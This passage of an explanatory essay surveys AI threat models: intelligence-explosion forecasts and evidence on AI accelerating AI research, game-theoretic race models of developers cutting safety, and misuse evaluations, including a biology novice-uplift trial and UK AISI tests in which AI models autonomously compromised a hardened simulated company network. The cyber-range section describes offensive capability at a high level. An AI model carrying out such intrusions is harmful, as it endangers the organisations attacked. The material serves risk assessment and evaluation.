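The strongest assumption in the model is that AI can do everything a researcher does. Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks in a project instantly, people do the rest, and no task can be skipped. Even if all the human researchers move to the remaining 10%, the work goes at most ten times as fast, however many AI systems there are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. It increases the amount of AI research work done per chip (efficiency), and it reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do (capability). If that share falls from 10% to 5%, the limit in the example rises from ten times to twenty. So an intelligence explosion can happen before AI does everything, if the human share shrinks fast enough. The paper's model deliberately leaves out limits on computing power for experiments, so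 it can't show whether the two kinds of bottleneck together would stop an explosion that neither would stop alone.

### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. A separate model supported its dates by estimating when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's programming better than the company's best engineers.

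One version of that model extrapolated the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The forecasters considered a steady doubling time for the horizon, but they also gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before.

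titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long essay from 2025, objected that this curve reaches infinity at a finite date whatever the data. The arithmetic is simple. If the first doubling takes *d* months, all the doublings together take

*d* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 10*d*

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. That date depends on how long the first doubling takes, but very little on what AI can do today. The table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

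| Time horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33 months | 24 months |
| 1 second | 86 months | 39 months |

An AI limited to one-second tasks needs more than four extra years on the steady curve and 15 extra months on the accelerating curve.

An infinite result does not by itself discredit a model. The growth equation with *r* = 1.5 also reaches infinity, after a little over six years in the example above, though some limit would intervene first. In that equation, growth accelerates because AI does more of the research. The forecasters applied the accelerating curve before counting any help from AI, so they needed a separate reason for it. They argued that a system that can manage a one-month project may need few new skills to manage a two-month one, and that an AI able to do anything people can do has no maximum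 task length. Both points make some acceleration plausible, but neither is a reason to choose 10% over 2%, and at 2% the infinite horizon arrives after 225 months instead of 45. To that extent the early date is a case of overconstraint, in which the result comes from an assumption rather than the cause under study.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters, accepted that titotal had found a few mistakes, for which they paid a $500 bounty, but denied that the criticisms overturned their main conclusion about superhuman coders. Lifland had put the probability of accelerating growth at 45%. They also defended publishing the least bad model available, since it shows where their estimates come from and gives others something to criticise and improve. This defence doesn't show that the model's assumptions are true, but *The practical value of flawed models*, which highly praises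 the critique, gives the defence some support. Its author had already found the accelerating curve suspicious, opened the forecasters' code and set the curve's probability to about zero, which a reader could not have done with an unexplained date.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this model with one that represents AI research in more detail, including the need for experiments. The new model predicted full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. METR's *Notes* describe a simpler version by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, with eight parameters, which puts 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. The two models give broadly similar dates, but Kwa based his on the AI Futures Project's, so their agreement is little extra evidence for those dates.

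### Can AI do the research?

The evidence from 2026 is strongest for tasks whose results a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Over the 20 months between these measurements, steady doubling every 4.5 months would have raised it to 22 hours, and the accelerating curve in the table would have raised it to 48. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, and even with perfect data the two curves would be hard to distinguish so early.

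AI models do worse when success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a more direct test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered, but whose answers were not yet published, so the agents could not have seen them. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the original researchers graded the agents' papers, and the team recorded its predictions before the runs. The agents did all the engineering, but the graders rejected both papers. In a repeat with a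 different AI model and different supporting software, the agents failed in the same ways.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that agents still struggle with critical parts of research beyond engineering. Whitfill and Wu's feedback loop starts from the assumption that AI can already replace human researchers completely. Kirgis and colleagues' study is small and stronger models have appeared since, but it is evidence against that assumption. AI could still speed up research a great deal, because engineering takes up much of a researcher's time.

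### Is AI already accelerating progress?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most important evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR had unusually deep access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

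Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Training runs also depend on computing power, which AI did not accelerate, so algorithms must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and *σ* is 1, labour must have grown by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra estimates roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report. At that rate, each researcher does about ten days' work in a day, which is more useful than having ten people on the same job.

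The calculation depends on the disputed elasticity. If the pace of improvement is proportional to research effort and has risen 2.5 times, equal weights and a balanced start give these increases in labour:

| *σ* | Increase in labour needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Impossible, because effort can at most double |
| 0.8 | 8.2 times |
| 1 | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 4.7 times |

Outsiders cannot properly check METR's explanation, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra notes that the removed material includes the reasons for crediting AI. There is also a rival explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that progress in OpenAI's models also doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody attributed that acceleration to AI doing the research, since AI agents were not yet good enough.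 Progress in Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar amount in late 2025, so the company may have made the same change later.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits this explanation fairly well. Three of its four measures show an acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth shows none, possibly because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

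Results from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, raised similar questions in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the loss, a measure of prediction error, of 13 models on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

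A commenter called gw replied in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that ordinary causes could explain the jump. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its model of about March 2026 combined two years of human research at once. Once it had solved its problems, the company could also use computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. That seems right, because a single break between two straight lines fits a backlog at least as well as a feedback loop, which should make the line bend further as AI improves.

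Pretraining is also only one part of AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that pretraining loss does not reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of overall capability show no matching break. To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use long outputs.

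### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people might draw from the Anthropic findings. One is that AI will soon automate AI research. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson considers the evidence strong for the former and moderate for the latter, and divides the feedback into three steps:

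1. **Better AI provides more research labour.** The recent gains at Anthropic suggest that this step is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
2. **More labour produces more total research effort.** A twofold acceleration is evidence against the strictest views about computing bottlenecks, but a bottleneck could still appear later.
3. **More effort produces better AI.** The evidence here has improved only a little. If nostalgebraist is right and AI labour did not cause the acceleration, progress must have become easier for some other reason, which would strengthen this step and weaken the case for the first.

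The elasticity table shows why the second step remains open. At *σ* = 0.8, roughly eightfold growth in labour explains today's acceleration, and neither a company nor METR would yet see a bottleneck. But research effort could never exceed 16 times its original level without more computing power. If labour was scarce to begin with, even *σ* = 0.5 fits the data. The lack of a visible bottleneck in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what happens once labour has grown a thousandfold.

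A similar problem affects *r*. Companies kept adding chips throughout the period METR studied, whereas the software explosion scenario assumes a fixed number. A better test would estimate how much computing power a company needs to reach a fixed level of capability, and check whether that amount falls faster and faster even after correcting for growth in computing power. AI companies hold most of the data for such a test.

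How much this uncertainty matters depends on the harm. A threat model in which one developer gains an overwhelming lead in a few months requires something close to an explosion, and therefore favourable values of both *r* and *σ*, whereas one in which safety work falls behind requires only fast progress. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and believes that society could not cope with that. The growth equation can't confirm this belief, because it models only the growth of AI capability. It leaves out safety research, regulators, developers' ability to slow down, and the ways capability could cause damage.

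## Race models of AI developers

A developer that slows down to make its AI safer may lose to one that doesn't. Race models of this pressure assume that careless development can end in disaster and use game theory to predict how careful the competitors will be.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, proposed a model that several later ones extend. It makes these assumptions:

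- Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
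- A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − *e* if a rival's works. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster.

The number *e* is called enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that enmity can be high even without hatred, because losing to anyone would be very bad for a team.

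Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth almost *s* − Δ to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard therefore overtakes if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. In a close race, the laggard cuts its precautions until its score equals the leader's, so the leader would lose if it took any more care. If ties go to the leader, this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing only its own choice.

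With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. The leader's expected payoff is 0.25 and the laggard's is 0.05. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win and their payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.2. But the laggard could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, overtake the leader and raise its own expected payoff to almost 0.8.

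### Knowing the rivals

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations, which for two teams give these safety levels (again with a maximum of 1):

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, both teams choose *μ*/(2*e*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *x*/(1 + *e*).
- If everyone knows every capability, the leader chooses Δ/*e*.

Here *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is 4, a team that abandons all precautions gains one point, a quarter of the gap between the least and most capable teams possible. The table shows the risk of disaster in three cases, calculated with the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' report.

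| Case | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 4, *e* = 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The first two rows show that, surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, so the winner is careless only if every team is weak, which is unlikely when *μ* is large. If every team knows every team's capability, the top two teams only need to be close in capability for the winner to be careless.

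In the last row, by contrast, enmity is lower and skill matters less, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. The result that more knowledge means more danger therefore depends on these two conditions, even within the model that produced it. The report's abstract states the result without mentioning this exception, although the text explains it.

Adding teams always raises the risk when teams know no one's capability, including their own, or when they know everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, the effect depends on *μ*. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to be reckless.

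### Adding luck

In the basic model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. Their competitors are two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, and the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

(*e* here is the mathematical constant, not enmity). They call *m* decisiveness. At *m* = 0 each developer is equally likely to win, and as *m* approaches infinity the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues'.

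The effect is clearest when two states are equally capable and know it. If one cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, where *e* is enmity. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2, because it wins half the time and then faces the extra risk. The gain and loss balance when *s* = 2/(*me*). The table sets *e* at 0.9.

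| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance that a score 0.1 higher wins | Safety of two equal states | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.44 | 56% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 | 78% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.04 | 96% |
| No limit (the basic model) | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A tie therefore means certain disaster in the basic model and no risk if luck matters enough. Public knowledge makes states that are far apart compete less and states that are close cut corners, but the second effect shrinks quickly as luck matters more, because cutting corners then does less to help a state win. With an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. Total ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge at every level of decisiveness, but that is little use to AI companies, which know roughly what their own models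 can do.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use two historical cases to illustrate how a race can start when capabilities are hidden and also when they are public. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so honest disclosure might have prevented that race. The public launch of Sputnik set off the space race between two close competitors. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model and don't test it, and building more missiles is different from skipping precautions.

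They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions count, which leads the basic model to understate the danger. The loser can cause an accident too, for example during testing. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each takes up to 45% fewer precautions than when only the winner's count, because part of the benefit goes to its rival.

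### Waiting and deploying

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models states that choose whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned how to make it safer. If hostility is only moderate, or the lagging state isn't very capable, that state waits unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the lagging state is fairly close behind, it takes the risk of deploying a technology it doesn't yet understand, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

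That contradicts the basic model's rule that a smaller lead means less safety. In both models, a competitor cuts corners to avoid losing. The results differ because this model also lets a state wait, and a state that has caught up can hope to win with a safer version.

Making the technology safer can also increase the risk of disaster. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a state will deploy a weapon once the chance of disaster is below 20%. At 25% it waits, and further research cuts the chance to 5% before it deploys. If early safety work had cut the 25% to 15%, the state would have deployed at once, at three times the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that taking more risks in response to safety improvements can weaken or reverse their benefit when competitors aren't yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

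### Companies that copy what works

Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the single contest with many rounds. In each round, a team develops safely or unsafely, and unsafe teams are faster and take a larger share of the market. In this evolutionary model, successful strategies spread through a population of teams, and no team has to calculate an equilibrium.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a two-company game of this type, with nine rounds on average and a large prize for the company that is ahead at the end. An unsafe company has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The table shows what a company can expect if both companies stick to one strategy.

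| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

Only unsafe development is stable if *p* is below about 0.515, and only safe development is stable if it is above about 0.921. Between those values, either can persist once both companies have adopted it, so a promise could move them from unsafe to safe development if each believes it. The basic model has no such middle range for evenly matched teams, since each can always win by being very slightly less careful than the other.

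However, the setback in this game ruins only the careless company, whereas a catastrophe would ruin both. Suppose that an unsafe winner ruins both companies with probability *p*. Staying safe against an unsafe rival is then worth 5.4 × (1 − *p*), and developing unsafely too is worth 68 × (1 − *p*). Unsafe development is now stable for any *p* below 1, so the upper threshold depended on the assumption that the setback spares the safe company. Safe development is still stable above 0.515, but a high risk no longer ensures that the companies will choose it.

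In the experiment, falling behind made players develop less safely, which fits the reckless laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same kind of game and found that their strategies were more extreme than people's. How people or AI systems play for small stakes is not very good evidence of what a company's board would do.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also treats racing as a single large cut in safety. A country either accepts a moratorium or races, which in the main version lowers safety from 1 to 0.85. For two equal rivals, let *W* be the winner's advantage, so that the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*. If both pause, each expects 1 − *W*/2. A country that raced alone could expect at most 0.85, even if racing guaranteed victory. So if the other side pauses, pausing is better whenever *W* is below 0.3. In the basic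 model, the same country would cut its precautions very slightly and win at almost no extra risk. Race models cannot show whether real developers can gain a decisive advantage from such small shortcuts, because that depends on how AI development works.

### Which results survive

| Result in the basic model | What happens when the assumptions change |
|---|---|
| More enmity means more risk | It survives luck and the option of waiting |
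| Total ignorance is the safest case | It survives luck, at least for two states |
| At high enmity, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge | Emery-Xu and colleagues reverse it by adding enough luck |
| The closer the race, the greater the risk | *Safety Not Guaranteed* reverses it for hostile rivals with a capable laggard |
| Equal teams abandon all precautions | It fails if luck matters or if shortcuts come only in large steps |

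The claim about enmity is the best candidate for a robust theorem. But every model in the table represents enmity as how bad it is to lose, so we would expect more enmity to make competitors try harder to win. The warning about public knowledge is fragile. Before using it, a policymaker would have to show that small leads decide AI races and that enmity between developers is high enough.

It would also be a mistake to use the basic model as an argument against safety audits. The dangerous information in that model is about capability, and the model cannot represent the effects of an auditor revealing that a company is skipping precautions.

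### What the basic model leaves out

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model interact only once, cannot make promises and are not accountable to anyone. The example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 shows how much each of these omissions matters.

A binding agreement on full precautions would remove the risk entirely and raise the leader's payoff from 0.25 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.05 to 0.2. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a weaker agreement that also helps, a commitment to share the winnings. If the winner had to hand over 0.2 of its payoff of 1, the laggard would have less reason to overtake, and the leader could raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.4. The leader would then expect 0.32 and the laggard 0.16, so even the likely winner would gain from the commitment. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements and joint projects as remedies but do not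 model them mathematically.

Repeated dealings could make an agreement hold without a court. If the teams ran the same race every year, the laggard could earn 0.2 a year by keeping its word. If it cheated, it would earn about 0.8 once and 0.05 a year after that, because the leader would stop cooperating. Keeping its word is therefore better if it expects more than five races. This works only if the loser of one race can still compete in the next. In the two-company game with nine rounds, a company could start safe and then copy its rival. That lowers the risk level at which safe development becomes stable only slightly, from 0.515 to about 0.502, because a rival that takes an early lead still wins the final prize and loses little to retaliation.

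Safety research would reduce how far precautions set a developer back. If full precautions set the leader back half a point instead of a whole one, its safety in the example would double to 0.5. Rivals have a reason to share such research when a disaster would hurt them both, although the invented weapon example shows how partial progress could tempt them to deploy sooner. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, the pact is self-enforcing.

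Regulators and customers can punish carelessness. *To regulate or not* includes a chance that an unsafe team is found out and sells nothing that round. Suppose two teams share a market worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1, and the unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast as the safe one. With no chance of exposure, the safe team earns 0.6 a round and the unsafe team earns 2.4. If the chance of exposure is above 37.5%, the safe team earns more on average, leaving aside any final prize.

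Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes for a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. In the basic model, precautions would then raise a team's score instead of lowering it, so every team would take all of them.

### The delay, the proposed limits and the accord

Several of these missing mechanisms have appeared in the real race. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

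The delay is consistent with the race model, in which a leader uses its lead to work on safety. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half of its lead. The company may also have acted out of concern for safety, to protect its reputation, or because it expected new laws. A single delay isn't enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

In the race model, the risk depends only on the winner's precautions, so postponing dangerous AI has no value. A delay at one company may do little to postpone it, because the others keep working. But six weeks of security work at Anthropic could still matter a great deal if its next model turned out to be the decisive one.

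On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A limit that everyone obeyed would remove the laggard's reason to cut corners, because no company could gain by passing it first. But companies would need a way to check one another's compliance. The suggested measure is how well a model predicts text. Kaplan warns that this misses what models learn from reinforcement learning, so a company might be able to keep racing through that training while staying within the limit.

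The White House accord came first, on 29 September, when six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, committed to internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as self-regulatory. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to set control standards and hold board reviews in January.

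In Han and colleagues' model, auditors could raise the chance that a careless company is exposed. But exposure protects people only if the company is penalized, and under a voluntary accord any penalty would have to come from customers, investors and public opinion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about the companies' earlier slowdowns, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Amodei has also proposed legislation. The principles Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* include audits, evaluators with employee-like access to companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A law of that kind would be much closer to the binding agreement in the example than anything the companies have signed.

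These events show that AI developers communicate, make public promises and deal with one another repeatedly, so the basic model gets the set-up of the race wrong, but they don't show that developers will keep those promises when doing so would put them at a disadvantage. The evidence to look for is how companies respond when a rival releases a stronger AI model. If the leading companies then shorten their safety testing, and do so more when the gap is small, they will be acting like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the companies just behind them take the biggest risks, *Safety Not Guaranteed* will describe the race better.

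## Misuse tests in biology and computer security

Researchers can test parts of a threat model in which someone misuses AI, but they can't stage a trial run of a race to build powerful AI. To avoid causing harm, they replace the dangerous task with a safe one and the criminal with a volunteer or an AI agent, so the experiment is itself a simplified model of the misuse. A fire drill similarly uses the real building and people but no smoke, so it can show how quickly everyone gets down the stairs but not whether they could find the stairs in a fire.

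Two tests published in 2026 simplify misuse in opposite ways. A biology trial had people do real laboratory work, but they were beginners and the AI models dated from mid-2025. A computer security test used some of the newest AI models but involved no people, not even to defend the network.

### Written tests and hands-on skill

The simplest threat model of biological misuse treats missing information as the barrier. Some people would like to cause harm but don't know how, and a chatbot that answers expert questions could tell them. If that is right, a written exam is a good measure of the danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning procedures and troubleshooting.

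Critics object that this threat model leaves out hands-on skill. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and which people usually learn by watching and practising. A written exam also leaves out the user. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. An AI model could therefore get full marks and make little difference to what a novice can do.

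### A trial with 153 novices

Most earlier studies of this question asked people to plan work on paper, and the few that involved laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

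The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Random assignment isolates (in Cartwright's sense) the effect of AI access because the two groups should otherwise be alike on average.

The five tasks represented the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals, safety training and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

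| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (*P* = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (*P* = 0.025) |

The difference was not statistically significant on the core tasks, or on any single task when the researchers counted all participants. But there were signs of a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

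### What held the novices back

The trial is good evidence that written tests overstate how much mid-2025 models could help a novice, but weaker evidence that hands-on skill was the reason. Growing cells takes a lot of hands-on skill, because people have to keep everything sterile and judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, many more than the researchers had expected, and AI seemed to help most with this task.

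The AI models were less useful for assembling DNA, where participants needed accurate technical advice and often got wrong answers. So a lack of accurate information may still have been a barrier, and more accurate models could remove it without any improvement in people's manual skills.

Another possible explanation is that participants used AI poorly. They had only four hours of training in it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. However, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory technique better from watching than from reading.

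A larger trial could separate these explanations by recruiting both novices and people with general laboratory training, and giving some of each group an older AI model and others a current one. If hands-on skill was the main barrier, the current model should help the trained people much more than the novices. If bad advice was the main barrier, the current model should help both groups.

### How much the trial could have missed

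Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, was only about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

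Whether this matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. About 95% of the AI group failed to complete the core tasks, so the trial is strong evidence against the claim that these models could turn a typical novice into a competent virologist in eight weeks. It can't exclude a smaller effect, such as a 1.4-fold improvement, which would raise the expected harm from this route by 40%, other things being equal.

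Some of the other simplifications made the participants' work easier than a real attempt, since they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Others made it harder, since participants had only eight weeks of half-days and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, as a determined person could. The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who are better at spotting an AI model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

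The most important limit is the age of the AI models. Anthropic has a lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons that aren't novel and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card, the company treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

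These judgements make it unsafe to apply the 2025 result to current models. But a company can decide out of caution to treat a model as dangerous, so its decision doesn't show how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory, which only a new trial could measure.

### A hardened network without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests AI models on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated small company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, on a task that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. But the network was weakly defended, so the test couldn't show whether the model could attack a well-defended one, as the journalist Quinn noted.

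To replace this simplification with something more realistic, AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI had planted a way into its earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one. It told each AI model to take control of the research department's Windows computers and gave no further guidance.

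In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| AI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
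| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The jump from no successes to complete success probably exaggerates the underlying improvement, because a run counts as a success only if every stage works. If an attack has ten stages, raising the chance of success at each stage from 60% to 95% raises the chance of completing the attack from 0.6% to 60%.

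*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a test that simplifies in other ways and shows a less abrupt rise. The test used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Two quite different tests therefore show a sharp improvement, though the perfect score occurred only in Zero Energy.

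### Which omissions matter

AISI disclosed the limits of its test, which Zorz (2026) lists in detail in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. These limits affect two possible conclusions differently.

| What AISI left out or changed | An AI model can find its own way through a hardened network | An AI model could break into a well-run company |
|---|---|---|
| The network had automatic protection but no security team | Harmless | Possibly essential |
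| OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off | Harmless | Changes the size of the risk |
| A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones | Makes the task easier, but the models still had to break into the internal systems | Possibly essential, because the outer defences went untested |
| Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked the latest updates | Makes the task easier by an unknown amount | Changes the size of the risk, and might be essential |
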